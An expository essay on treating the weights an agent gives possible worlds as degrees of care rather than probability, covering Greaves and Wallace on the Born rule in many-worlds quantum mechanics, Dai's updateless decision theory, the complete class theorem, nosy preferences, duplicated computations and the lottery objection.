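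## Weights as care: the idea in quantum branching and in updateless decision theory

A caring measure gives each world a weight that expresses how much an agent cares about what happens there, and not how likely the world is to be real. Let m(w) be the weight of world w, and V(w, f) how good the outcome is in w if the agent follows policy f. The agent picks the policy with the highest value of

Σ m(w) V(w, f), summed over the worlds.

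This is the usual calculation of expected utility, with m in place of a probability. An agent with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for two worlds may be certain that both exist, but it counts a gain in the first as nine times as important as the same gain in the second. Only the product of weight and value affects its choices, so it is unclear whether anyone can separate the two.

Dai proposed the idea on the everything-list in 2001, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves reached it from quantum mechanics two years later. The quantum version is easier to start with because physics supplies a set of weights.

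### Caring about one's successors

In the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible result of an experiment occurs in its own branch, and the experimenter has a successor in each. Experiments confirm the Born rule, under which the probability of a result equals the weight of its branch, meaning the branch's squared amplitude. But if every result is certain to happen, it is unclear what a probability of 2/3 means, or why it should be 2/3 and not 1/2 when there are two results.

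In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves (2003) argues that an experimenter who knows she will have two successors, and knows what each will see, has nothing left to be unsure about. Some defenders of Everett disagree, saying that she should feel unsure which successor she will become. On Greaves's view, the experimenter still has to weigh her successors' interests against each other, and Greaves proposes that she should care about them in proportion to their squared amplitudes.

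In Greaves's example, a physicist is about to measure a particle's spin, which can come out up or down. If you sign a form, your spin-up successor will have to eat olives, which you hate, and your spin-down successor will get chocolate. If you don't sign, neither gets anything. Suppose chocolate is worth 1 to you, nothing is worth 0 and olives are worth −1. If the spin-down branch has a weight of p, signing is worth

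p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1,

so you should sign if p is above 1/2. Someone who thought that only one result would happen, with a probability p of spin-down, would do the same sum. On Greaves's account, you sign because you care more about the successor who gets the chocolate.

Self-locating uncertainty does arise a moment later, after the measurement but before either successor has looked at the result. Each knows that both branches exist but not which one she is in. One could work out what a successor should do then and require the earlier experimenter to plan accordingly. Greaves accepts that this argument works but thinks it obscures the real reason for the choice, which is the experimenter's concern for both successors.

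Defenders of the caring measure also have to explain why experiments support quantum mechanics, since on Everett's view every sequence of results occurs in some branch. Greaves conjectures that the measure can explain this because it sets the odds at which someone will bet. A Dutch book argument applies, as it does to ordinary probabilities. A person who revises her confidence in a theory in a non-standard way after seeing a result will accept bets that lose money in every branch. Greaves admits that this argument doesn't work against someone who regards the result as irrelevant to the theory and doesn't change her confidence.

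### The Deutsch-Wallace argument

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that a rational agent who believes in many worlds has to follow the Born rule. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, developed this argument into a formal proof. The version in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (Wallace, 2009) has no premise about likelihood.

Suppose spin-up and spin-down have equal amplitudes. Bet A pays a prize on up, and bet B pays the same prize on down. The agent cares about the prize but not the spin.

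1. After either bet, each successor could erase all record of the spin and keep only the prize, or the lack of one. She doesn't mind doing so. Erasing the record may cause further branching, but Wallace assumes that an agent does not care about branching that leaves everyone's rewards unchanged. He calls this branching indifference.
2. Wallace also assumes diachronic consistency, which means that an agent's preferences agree with those her successors will have. She is therefore indifferent between bet A and bet A followed by erasure, and likewise for bet B.
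3. After the erasure, both bets leave one branch with the prize and one without, at equal amplitudes. This is the same physical state in both cases. Under the assumption of state supervenience, an agent's preferences depend only on the state that her act produces, so she is indifferent between the two erased bets.
4. It follows that she is indifferent between A and B, and so cares equally about the two branches.

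Suppose that up has a weight of 2/3 and down has 1/3, and that the bet pays on up. The winning successor could measure another particle to split her branch into two, each with a weight of 1/3. Nobody's reward changes, so the original agent is indifferent to the split. There would then be three branches of equal weight, two of them with the prize. By an extension of the argument for two branches, the agent cares equally about all three, so the original prize branch must get 2/3 of her concern.

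Wallace extends this to other weights and rewards. He proves that an agent who satisfies all his axioms ranks acts by the sum of squared amplitude times utility. Ordinary decision theory has no equally strong result, since it lets two rational people with the same evidence assign different probabilities to rain tomorrow.

Greaves doubts that the argument compels anyone. The earlier versions she discusses assume that an agent is indifferent between methods of measurement. But one method may create two branches and another a hundred, and a person who cares about how many successors she has will not be indifferent. Greaves therefore accepts the Born rule as close to a basic principle of rationality, supported by the lack of good alternatives. In Wallace's later proof, indifference between methods of measurement is a theorem, but the proof assumes branching indifference, which also rules out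 caring about the number of successors.

### Counting branches

Caring equally about every branch instead, on the grounds that all one's successors are equally real, would ruin the evidence for quantum mechanics. Suppose a physicist makes ten measurements, and in each one the result "up" has a weight of 0.9. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of results, only 56, about 5 per cent, contain eight or more ups, but these carry about 93 per cent of the total weight. As the number of measurements grows, almost all observers, counted equally, see results that contradict the Born rule. *The measure problem in no-collapse (many worlds) quantum mechanics* (2015) makes this point without recommending the simple count, and argues that nothing in the many-worlds theory privileges the measure that makes observers who see such results negligible.

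Wallace replies that equal counting gives inconsistent values. Suppose a measurement has two results and a reward worth r follows one of them. Under equal counting, the bet is worth r/2. If the winner then makes another measurement with two results, two of the three branches contain the reward and the bet is worth 2r/3, even though the winner gains nothing from the extra measurement. A revised rule that counts one branch for each possible result also fails, because it would allow faster-than-light signals, as *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) points out.

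Someone who wants many successors can escape the inconsistency by giving up branching indifference, but there is no definite number of branches to care about. Branches form through decoherence, in which a system's interactions with its surroundings stop different results from interfering with each other. Decoherence does not determine exactly where one branch ends and the next begins. A slightly different description can change the number of branches enormously without changing the total weight of the branches with a given result. Greaves and Wallace both rely on this reply, which is the stronger one because it does not depend on what anybody wants.

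If it makes no sense to ask how many branches there are, it is puzzling how there can be vast numbers of them. Saunders (2022), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, answers by dividing the quantum state into branches of equal amplitude and counting those. The ratios then agree with the Born rule, so a result with a weight of 2/3 has twice as many branches as one with 1/3. Saunders models the method on how Boltzmann counted the microscopic states of a gas. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) objects that this counting rule follows neither from Saunders's conception of probability nor from the core postulates of quantum mechanics. The rule also does little to persuade anyone who doubts that amplitudes matter, because it uses amplitudes to decide what counts as one branch.

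### Price's objections

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, partly endorses the caring measure. He agrees with Greaves that it is better than an appeal to uncertainty, and thinks it need not be limited to one's own successors. But if every branch is real, an agent can have preferences about the whole collection of branches, and Price sees no reason why rationality should require her to rank collections by a weighted sum.

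In Price's main example, a shark bites off your right leg at Bondi Beach, and surgeons offer to replace it. You then learn that they will copy your whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward with no legs. Most people would be less happy with this than with a small risk of losing both legs themselves. Price finds that being told the other ward is in a branch of very low weight doesn't help.

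The example raises two difficulties, one of which is about fairness. A weighted sum always allows a large loss to one person if enough others gain a little, and many people reject this when they divide goods within a group. Price imagines leaving $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Nobody is worse off under the second will, but many would call it unjust.

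The other difficulty is explaining why weight should matter at all. Before an ordinary operation, you give little thought to the version of you who comes out worse, because you are confident that he will never exist. On Everett's view he certainly will exist, and his pain is real however low his weight. Greaves says of low-weight successors that there is "less of them", though they are no less real. Price doesn't see why the amount of a person should affect how much his suffering matters.

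Wallace answers the point about fairness by adjusting the utilities. An agent who especially dislikes bad outcomes can give them a very low utility and still follow the Born rule. If she refuses to accept a dire punishment on any branch, however small its weight, she violates Wallace's axiom of continuity. He concedes that the proof needs this axiom mainly to rule out infinite utilities.

Adjusting the utility of each outcome does not capture a concern for equality between branches. Finkelstein (2009), in *Has the Born rule been proven?*, describes an Egalitarian who values money in proportion to its amount but wants his descendants to fare alike. Given two branches of equal weight, he prefers a bet that pays $2 in one and $3 in the other to a bet that pays $1 and $4. This preference can violate diachronic consistency, because he cares about equality between his grandchildren in different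 branches, while each of his children cares only about their own children. Wallace holds that widespread conflict of this kind would make rational action impossible, since agents branch trillions of times a second. Finkelstein replies that nobody makes decisions that often. He adds that an agent who follows the Born rule also cares about the weights of her successors' branches, while the successors themselves do not.

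Wallace (2005) had considered a similar worry in *Three kinds of branching universe*, an unpublished paper that he warns he may no longer endorse. He imagines a detector that displays the weight of your branch on a dial, and asks why you should care about the reading. He answers that no such device is possible in quantum mechanics, because branches have no exact boundaries and so no successor has a definite weight of her own. This answers the worry about the dial, but a group of branches with a given result still has a weight, and Price can ask why that weight should matter.

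*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) finds the formal proof mostly correct but the case for several axioms inadequate. It also argues that using decoherence to explain branches does not work as expected without the Born rule. Greaves had noticed a related problem. Interference may be common between branches of very low amplitude, so we need a reason to neglect them before we can say what the branches are.

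The proof shows that the Born rule is hard to avoid for an agent who judges each branch separately and wants to agree with her successors, but it gives an agent with preferences about the whole collection of branches much less reason to change those preferences.

### Two kinds of caring

In *Transcript discussion Albert* (2007), the philosopher David Papineau distinguishes two ways of caring about a branch. One resembles wanting and is up to the individual, while the other resembles expecting and is supposed to respond to features of the world, as a belief does. Greaves's caring measure is of the second kind, since she thinks a rational agent ought to match it to the squared amplitudes.

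The philosopher David Albert suggested a rule that tests the distinction. An agent multiplies each branch's weight by her successor's body mass there, so she cares more about branches where she is fatter. If two branches have equal squared amplitudes and she weighs 60 kilograms in one and 90 in the other, she gives them shares of 0.4 and 0.6. To find out whether she simply prefers being fat, Albert would offer her a choice between being fat for certain and thin for certain, with no branching. If she is indifferent, body mass is a weight in her decisions and not something she wants.

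Wallace objects that an agent who cares more about her heavier successors will want them to gain weight in the branches where they win and to diet where they lose, though they want to do neither. His axiom of diachronic consistency excludes such a rule for caring. Papineau defends the Born rule by arguing that nobody can justify acting on ordinary probabilities either, so believers in many worlds are no worse off if they take the rule as basic. Price disagrees about ordinary probabilities, which he thinks are simply guides to action when one doesn't know what will happen.

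### Dai's question about the real measure

Dai's version of the idea came from thinking about all logically possible universes, where there may be no quantum amplitudes to guide anyone. In the 2001 discussion, Dai supposes that only two universes are possible, A with a measure of 0.9 and B with 0.1. Their histories are the same until an experiment gives result "a" in A and "b" in B. Before the experiment, somebody offers you an even bet of $10 on "a". If you go by the measure, the bet is worth

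0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8,

so you should take it. But if you care only about what happens in B, you should refuse, because there you would lose $10. The measure affects your decision only if you let it into your utility function, and Dai asks why you must.

Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that measure determines what you are likely to experience, so a person who bets on B will probably find himself in A and lose. He added that someone in a single world who always bet on unlikely results would also do badly. Dai answered that evolution would eliminate such people in a single world, but that with many universes they would do well in the ones they care about and would be as successful by their own standard as Finney would be by his.

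Greaves describes the same symmetry within quantum mechanics. Creatures that ignore weight will tend to die out in high-weight branches, but they can consistently reply that they don't care about that. She still regards them as irrational, while Dai doesn't think they are making a mistake.

Finney also suggested that a universe might have nine times the measure because someone simulates it nine times as often, which would plausibly make its inhabitants more likely to experience it. Dai pointed out that the inhabitants would notice no difference, and saw no obvious reason for them to care nine times as much. People can also care about things they will never observe, as when they write a will.

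Dai therefore proposed that all possible universes exist and that there is no objective measure over them. Each agent chooses its own measure and uses a theory of everything to work out how to act given that choice. For example, an agent that cares mostly about universes that are quick to compute should act as if large-scale quantum computers were impossible, though it could still believe that some universes contain them.

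### Four readings of probability

In the 2009 post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai lists four interpretations of the weights an agent gives to possible worlds and finds a difficulty in each.

| Which worlds are real | What a weight measures | Dai's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | Belief about which world is real | It seems arbitrary which world is real, and lucky that it contains life. We know nothing about how it came to be the real one. |
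| All of them | Belief about which world one is in | Before any observation there is no reason to favour one world, but the weights cannot all be equal. |
| All, to different degrees | How real each world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and we know nothing about what makes them so. |
| All of them | How much one cares about each world | The choice of weights seems arbitrary, though values may be allowed to be. It also adds a hard problem to the existing ones about values. |

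The third interpretation is known as reality fluid. On this view, an agent can be wrong about how real a world is, just as it can be wrong about how heavy a stone is. Under a caring measure, by contrast, two agents with different weights may agree about every fact and differ only in what they care about. Reality fluid also leaves Dai's 2001 question unanswered, because an agent that knew exactly how real each world was could still ask why it should care about the worlds in that proportion.

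Dai leans towards the fourth interpretation because it tolerates arbitrariness best. Weights that an agent holds before observing anything should reflect total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information. Saying that evolution put this information into our genes only moves the problem back, because evolution would need a starting point of its own.

A commenter on the post objected that if weights are a matter of choice, one might as well care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Dai replied that people do not care in this way, and that they avoid doing so for the same reason they don't change their utility function to make everything infinitely good. Dai suggests that if you would not spend all your money on lottery tickets after somebody proved to you that all possible worlds are real, you may already care more about simple worlds. The reply explains why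 most people will not start caring only about worlds that turn out well, but it does not show that an agent which already did so would be making a mistake.

### Why UDT suggests this reading

A UDT agent never changes its weights, so in counterfactual mugging it still gives heads a weight of 1/2 even when it knows that the coin landed tails. That weight would be wrong as a current belief about the coin, but as a measure of how much the agent cares about what happens after heads, it can stay the same whatever the agent learns.

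In most situations, a UDT agent nevertheless behaves as if it had updated. Suppose it gives three worlds weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and sees a red light, which appears only in the last two. It can take a bet that gains 10 in the second world and loses 12 in the third. If its response to the light affects nothing in the first world, the bet adds

0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 0.6

to its total, so it accepts. A Bayesian agent would rescale the remaining weights to 0.6 and 0.4, calculate a gain of 1.2 and accept too. Rescaling doubles the figure but cannot change its sign. The two agents can differ only when a response to the light also affects a world where the light never appears, as it can if a predictor is involved. Dai accordingly regards expected utility with Bayesian updating as an approximation to UDT that usually works.

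UDT makes the same choices whether or not the weights are beliefs, but this does not prove that the weights express care. One could equally read them as the probabilities the agent had at the start and committed to using. The caring interpretation has the advantage of explaining why the agent would still want to use the weights after learning more.

### What physics adds

An agent that accepts Wallace's axioms is not free to choose its weights for quantum branches. His proof does not apply to Dai's universes A and B, because it relies on physical operations that turn one bet into another. A successor can erase a record or split her branch, so that two different bets lead to the same state. Nobody can split universe A into equal parts to compare it with B, or exchange a prize in one for a prize in the other by erasing a record. The two universes also share no quantum state whose squared amplitudes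 could serve as weights.

An agent can combine the two kinds of weight. Suppose it gives 0.4 of its concern to a universe where quantum mechanics holds, and one result of a measurement there has a squared amplitude of 3/4. If the agent follows the Born rule within that universe, it gives the branches with this result 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3 of its total concern. Physics supplies the 3/4 but does not determine the 0.4.

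## Checking whether a caring measure is well defined

If physics does not determine how much an agent cares about one universe compared with another, there may be no definite number to find. The agent's choices might not fit any set of weights, or might fit many different sets equally well. Even a unique set of weights might make learning impossible, or let the agent justify anything it liked.

### The complete class theorem

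Suppose there are finitely many worlds and finitely many deterministic policies, and the agent may also choose between policies at random. Suppose we already know V(w, f), the value of the outcome in world w under policy f. A policy is admissible if no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. By the complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, a policy is admissible exactly when it maximizes Σ m(w) V(w, f) for some positive weights m(w).

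One half of the proof is short. If every weight is positive, a policy that did better in one world and no worse in the others would have a higher sum. A policy with the highest sum must therefore be admissible. Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, sketches the other half with a geometric argument:

1. Treat each policy as a point, with one coordinate for its value in each world.
2. By randomising between two policies, the agent can reach any point on the line between them. The points within its reach therefore form a solid shape without dents.
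3. Take the point of an admissible policy. The points that would be better in every world form another shape without dents, and the agent can reach none of them. A straight line, or a flat surface if there are more than two worlds, can always separate two such shapes.
4. The slope of this boundary gives the rate at which gains in one world make up for losses in another, and so the ratio of the weights. Every point within reach lies on the boundary or below it, so the policy has the highest weighted sum. With finitely many policies, one can always choose a boundary that makes every weight positive.

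In Demski's example there are two worlds and four acts. The first three acts are worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1), and the fourth is inferior to all three, so the agent can ignore it. Neither the second nor the third act beats the first in both worlds. But an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the second and third can expect 5.5 in each world, so the first act is not admissible. No weighting of the worlds makes the first act best, either. If the first world has a weight of p, the second and third acts are worth 10 − 9p and 1 + 9p, and the larger of these is always at least 5.5, while the first act is worth 2. An agent that picks the second act shows only that its p is at most 1/2.

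The theorem concerns a single choice of policy, and an agent that makes several separate choices might seem to need different weights for each. Consider a cautious agent that always picks the option with the best worst case across two worlds. If it can have either 10 in the first world only or 1 in both, it takes 1 in both, which requires a weight of at most 1/10 on the first world. If the 10 is in the second world instead, the same choice requires a weight of at least 9/10 on the first, so no single measure fits both choices. If a coin toss in each world decides which offer the agent receives, however, a policy of always taking the 10 is worth 5 in each world and a policy of always taking the 1 is worth 1, so the cautious agent prefers the first policy. An agent that chooses one policy for everything it might face, as UDT requires, will therefore act on a single measure.

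The second step of the proof can fail when an agent forgets or has copies. Suppose a program runs twice in each of two worlds, and each run presses X or Y. The first world has value 1 if both runs press X, and the second has value 1 if both press Y. If each run tosses its own fair coin, the expected value is 1/4 in each world, and no other probability of pressing X does at least as well in both. Yet for any weights on the worlds, always pressing X or always pressing Y has a higher weighted sum, so no caring measure makes tossing coins the best policy. The theorem applies again if the runs share a random number. They can then both press X half the time and both press Y half the time, which has expected value 1/2 in each world.

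Demski prefers this argument to Dutch books because it offers the agent a better policy for the problem it actually faces and does not rely on losses in hypothetical bets. But the theorem assumes that the agent already has a utility function, as *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) points out. Demski describes how to construct the values from an agent's ranking of outcomes within each world, but the agent still needs such a ranking for every world.

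The proof does not require the agent to be uncertain which world is real. Replacing the worlds with people gives a result that resembles a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If nobody can gain from a change to a collective decision unless somebody else loses, the decision maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Harsanyi's weights express how much each person counts. Demski warns that weights for people and weights for worlds need not be the same kind of thing just because the same mathematics yields both. The theorem is therefore equally compatible with a caring measure and a probability, and we cannot use it to determine which of the two an agent has.

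So suitable weights exist when there are finitely many worlds, the values are given and shared randomness is available. Infinite sets of worlds need further conditions. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) proves a version that requires values to vary continuously from world to world. Under the broader assumptions of *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), an admissible policy may be only a limit of policies that maximise weighted sums.

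### Weights and values

The weights that exist are not unique. If we multiply a world's weight by any positive number k and divide all its values by k, the product stays the same:

k m(w) × V(w, f)/k = m(w) V(w, f).

Each world can have a different k. The table shows two agents who can win the same prize in either of two worlds.

| | Weight of world 1 | Prize in world 1 | Weight of world 2 | Prize in world 2 | Weight × prize |
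|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 in each world |
| Second agent | 0.9 | 5/9 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 in each world |

The first agent cares equally about both worlds. The second cares nine times as much about world 1 but thinks the prize is worth nine times as much in world 2. They accept and refuse the same bets, so nobody could tell them apart by their choices.

Economists face the same difficulty when they try to infer beliefs from bets, and they call it the problem of state-dependent utility. *Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) gives the example of hyperinflation. You might prefer a bet that pays one dollar if there is no hyperinflation to a bet that pays ten dollars if there is. This could mean that you think hyperinflation is unlikely, or just that ten dollars would buy very little if it happened. Savage (1954) and Anscombe and Aumann (1963)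 made the probabilities unique by assuming that utility is state-independent, meaning that a given prize is worth the same whatever happens. Any difference in how the agent bets must then come from the probabilities.

For hyperinflation, a suitable prize makes the assumption plausible. Matolcsi suggests a happy planet that appears too far away for anything on Earth to affect it. If you are indifferent between the planet appearing if hyperinflation happens and the planet appearing if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.1, your probability of hyperinflation is 10 per cent.

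This method doesn't work for a caring measure, because the assumption settles the point in dispute. Suppose an agent would give up two happy planets in universe B for one in universe A. If a happy planet is worth the same everywhere, A has twice the weight of B. But the agent could equally say that the universes have the same weight and that a planet is worth half as much in B, perhaps because B is already full of life. Matolcsi notices a similar problem with bets about how many alien civilisations exist, since one more happy planet may add less where there are many already. With hyperinflation, we can check whether the resulting probability fits the economic evidence, but if A and B both certainly exist, there is no likelihood to check the weights against.

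One could look inside the agent instead. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two descriptions can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. A program could store its weights and its values in separate tables, which an engineer could read. Another program might make the same choices but store only the products of weights and values, so there would be no separate weights to find.

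Choices can still reveal some differences. In the comments on *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (Matolcsi, 2026), Matolcsi distinguishes wanting people to be happy from giving more weight to moments that are already happy. Someone with the first attitude may not mind whether an extra unit of happiness goes to a happy world or a miserable one, while someone with the second would rather improve the happy world. Bets would distinguish these two people, but they would not show whether the second gives the happy world more weight or values each unit of happiness there more.

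An agent's choices therefore do not determine a unique caring measure, although they do show which worlds have zero weight. This is harmless for a designer who only wants good decisions and can fix a unit of value for all worlds before choosing the weights. It matters more for the claim that two agents can agree about every fact and differ only in how much they care about each world, because their weights may differ even when their preferences are the same, unless they use the same unit.

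### Learning with fixed weights

An agent that never changes its weights can still learn from experience. Suppose that the agent makes one observation x in each world, and that its response to x affects only the worlds where x occurs. The weighted sum then splits into one part for each observation:

Σ m(w) V(w, f(x)), summed over the worlds where x occurs.

The agent can maximise each part separately. Rescaling the weights in a part turns them into the conditional probabilities that Bayes's rule prescribes and, as in the earlier example of the red light, does not change which act is best. The best policy by the prior weights therefore takes, for every observation, the act with the best conditional expectation. This result is the Bayes rule theorem in *Chapter 3 Statistical Decision Theory*, from a set of University of Bath course notes.

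For example, an agent might care equally about two universes. Coins land heads 90 per cent of the time in the first and 50 per cent in the second, and the agent divides its concern within each universe in the same proportions. Before it sees a toss, the weights are 0.45 for heads in the first universe, 0.05 for tails there, and 0.25 for each result in the second. When it sees heads, it still cares about the tails worlds as much as before, but its next act can affect only the heads worlds, which have weights of 0.45 and 0.25. It therefore acts as if the first universe had a probability of 0.45/0.7, or about 64 per cent, which is what Bayes's rule gives.

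Matolcsi describes this kind of learning as following one branch of a policy. Someone who cares about both worlds full of dragons and worlds without them should plan to buy a sword only after seeing a lot of dragons. If a sword costs 1 and is worth 5 where there are dragons, this plan gains 4 in the dragon worlds and loses nothing in the others. A person who has seen no dragons doesn't buy a sword, but may still care about the dragon worlds.

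Weights can also follow Bayes's rule when they clearly measure influence. *Complete Class* reports a result by Andrew Critch about a group whose members have different beliefs and goals, and who choose a joint policy that is admissible by their own expectations. Suppose two members start with equal weight, and one expects a certain observation with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. The first has four times as much at stake in what the group does after that observation, so the best joint policy gives that member four times the other's weight if it occurs. The weights change even though the members' values do not, because the members are in effect betting their influence on their predictions.

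### Nosy preferences

Learning is harder if the values that are correct in one world also concern what happens in another. Writers on UDT call such preferences "nosy".

Suppose an agent cares equally about two worlds. Cows have feelings in A, where a meal of beef is worth −10, and have none in B, where it is worth 4. If each set of values concerns only its own world, the agent abstains in A and eats beef in B. Now suppose that A's values also condemn beef eaten in B, with a fraction n of their full strength. A meal in B then adds

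½ × 4 − ½ × 10n = 2 − 5n

to the weighted sum. If n is above 0.4, the agent abstains in B even when it is certain that the cows there feel nothing. An agent that updated by Bayes's rule and then followed B's values would eat the beef.

A nosy preference is different from doubt about the evidence. If a machine that sometimes fails reports that cows have no feelings, the agent should still give some weight to the possibility that they do, and may have ordinary reasons not to eat them. An agent with a nosy preference would still prefer not to eat cows even if it were certain that they had no feelings. This can seem confused, since the reason for not eating cows is that they suffer, but nosy preferences are not always unreasonable. For example, a person might hope that torture fails in a universe whose inhabitants all approve of it.

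Nosy preferences are also why the AI in Demski's example kept making rainbows after it learned that humans wanted puppies. A designer who wants an AI to learn human values therefore has reason to consider only candidate values that concern their own worlds. Otherwise, candidates that the evidence has ruled out will keep influencing the AI's actions. This influence is smaller if each candidate's total concern across worlds is fixed, because any concern for other worlds then reduces the concern for its own.

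If the total value is a sum of separate amounts for what happens in each world, one can also regroup the sum by place. Each meal in B then has a fixed value of 2 − 5n, wherever that value comes from. Bayes's rule works again for evidence about which world the agent is in, but the agent still can't learn to ignore A's values when it is in B.

Regrouping does not help if the preference is about how the worlds compare. Finkelstein's Egalitarian, who wants his descendants in different branches to fare alike, cannot work out what to do in one branch without knowing what will happen in the others. His preferences cannot be split into a separate part for each observation. For him, fixed weights do not lead to Bayes's rule, and a weighted sum over worlds misdescribes what he wants.

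### Duplicate and thick computations

Even with definite weights for worlds, one has to decide how to add up what happens to several instances of a program within a world. This is a problem if the program's goal concerns the experiences of its own instances, but not if the goal is impersonal, such as making paperclips.

Matolcsi illustrates this with Sleeping Beauty and chocolate. At each awakening, Beauty can choose to receive a chocolate if the coin fell heads, or to receive one if a fresh random number falls below p. The value of p that makes her indifferent could serve as her probability of heads. If two identical chocolates that she forgets are worth twice as much as one, the random number is worth ½ × p + ½ × 2p = (3/2)p. Betting on heads is worth 1/2, so p is 1/3. If the second chocolate adds nothing, what matters after tails is the chance of at least one, and she is indifferent when

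½ × p + ½ × (1 − (1 − p)²) = ½,

which gives a p of about 0.382. If the second chocolate adds half as much as the first, p is about 0.354. The result also depends on the random numbers. If a single number covered both awakenings and the second chocolate added nothing, p would be 1/2. Her apparent probability of heads thus varies with her view of repeated experiences, although she knows that the coin is fair.

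If duplicates count in full, an agent can make its pleasures more important by copying itself. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky considers a person who runs on a computer and buys a lottery ticket. If she wins, the computer makes many copies of her, lets them enjoy the news for a few seconds and then merges them. If the ticket has one chance in a million and the computer makes a billion copies, the winners outweigh the losers by about a thousand to one for those few seconds, but after the merger the losers outweigh the single winner by about a million to one. Someone who weighted experiences in this way would pay for extra copies before every pleasant moment, which most people would regard as foolish.

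One way to avoid the problem is to give two copies of the same computation no more weight than one. Miller and Turchin include this option in their account of Yudkowsky's argument. This option removes the reason to make copies, but it also implies that torturing a second identical instance does no further harm. And two runs whose inputs differed by a single pixel would be different computations and count as two, so a trivial change could double the total.

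Copying might instead divide the original's weight among the copies. The total would then stay the same, as the total squared amplitude does when quantum branches split. Miller and Turchin point out that the shares would depend on how the copies were made. If a machine makes ten copies at once, each gets a tenth, but if it makes each copy from the previous one, the last gets only 1/1,024. The copies could otherwise be identical, so nothing about their present state would explain why one matters so much more than another.

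The same question arises for hardware. Yudkowsky imagined the Ebborians, flat beings who differ in thickness, to illustrate how much measure a person has. A computer with thick wires could similarly be sliced lengthwise into two thinner computers that keep running the same program in step. If two runs count double, either the thick computer already counted double or the cut added value without changing the computation. One commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* suggests treating a transistor many atoms wide as many copies in one place, but admits that this has problems. For instance, a program would matter more on an old, bulky chip than on a modern one, and doubling the width of the wires would double its importance.

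A safety system that runs one program on three processors and takes a majority vote could count as one instance or three, and decision theory doesn't settle which. A measure over individual instances therefore has no definite values until somebody chooses a counting rule, and every rule proposed here has implications that are hard to accept. A designer can instead leave the weights of worlds unchanged and state how repeated experiences add up within each world.

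### The lottery objection

In a comment, Yudkowsky objects that if we could really choose the weights, a person could resolve to care only about the future selves who win the lottery. She could plan only for winning and would still find the next day that she had lost. A quantum coin toss splits her measure equally between the two results, whatever she wants. After a hundred tosses, the branch where every toss landed heads has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Yudkowsky suspects that experience and anticipation work at a more basic level than values do.

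This objection to the caring measure only partly succeeds. The view does not imply that caring about winners produces more of them. Its defenders can agree that nearly all of the person's successors will lose and be disappointed, and one commenter replied to Yudkowsky along these lines. But the objection shows how little the view rules out. Suppose a ticket costs £1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of paying £500,000. With ordinary weights, each ticket loses 50 pence on average. An agent that gives winning worlds slightly more than twice their ordinary weight will buy as many tickets as it can. If it gives losing worlds no weight, it has no reason to prefer eating to starving once it has lost.

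For a lottery that depends on a quantum measurement, Wallace's axioms exclude such weights, because the successors who lose will care about their own futures. Other replies are meant to apply to any kind of world. One is that values can't be chosen, so announcing a resolution doesn't change them. An agent that can rewrite its own code could change its weights, but it would judge the change by the weights it has now. If these are ordinary, it will expect its altered self to lose £500 on every thousand tickets, so it won't make the change.

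Another commenter argues that a person avoids jumping off a cliff because she cares about whoever is connected to her present self by a certain kind of causal chain, and that natural selection probably determined which kind. This plausibly explains why people don't care only about lottery winners, but it doesn't apply to a program, whose weights come from a designer or a training process.

A designer could have the program commit to its weights before it learns anything about its ticket. If it has no reason at that stage to favour any number, it will treat all the possible winning numbers alike, and buying a particular ticket later won't change this. Prior commitment therefore prevents an agent from adjusting its weights to suit its purchases, but the agent could still give extra weight, from the beginning, to every world in which its own ticket wins, whatever the number.

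A further reply to Yudkowsky proposes two limits on how arbitrary a measure can be. It must have a finite description, because it has to fit in the agent's brain, and it should not give zero weight to any part of reality. These limits exclude some measures, such as one that ignores losers entirely, but they allow one that counts winners a thousand times as much as losers, because that rule is short and gives every world some weight.

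Matolcsi raises the same worry about a man who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. It seems wrong to treat this as a matter of taste, like a preference for vanilla ice cream. In the comments on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai says that the right beliefs and decisions are not arbitrary even if the weights are, because they follow from an agent's preferences in a lawful way. If the man cares about worlds roughly as other people do, he has made a mistake, since he and everyone he knows have looked into thousands of rooms without finding Bigfoot. But if he has always given enormous weight to worlds where Bigfoot appears for the first time today, his estimate is consistent with his weights, and nothing he has observed so far counts against them.

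## Weighting infinitely many worlds by simplicity

If an agent gives infinitely many worlds the same weight, the total is infinite, or zero if that weight is zero. Unequal weights can have a positive, finite total, but most of them must be tiny. If the total is 1, at most 1,000 worlds can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, and at most a million can have a weight of a millionth or more. The weights must therefore shrink towards zero, whatever order the agent lists the worlds in.

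The total weight has to be finite so that the agent can compare gains with losses. Carrying an umbrella helps it in infinitely many worlds and hinders it in infinitely many others, so with equal weights both sums are infinite. Matolcsi describes an infinite grid of houses, each with three happy people and one unhappy person. This seems better than a grid with one happy and three unhappy people in each house. But both grids contain infinitely many people of each kind, so moving people between houses could turn the better grid into the worse one.

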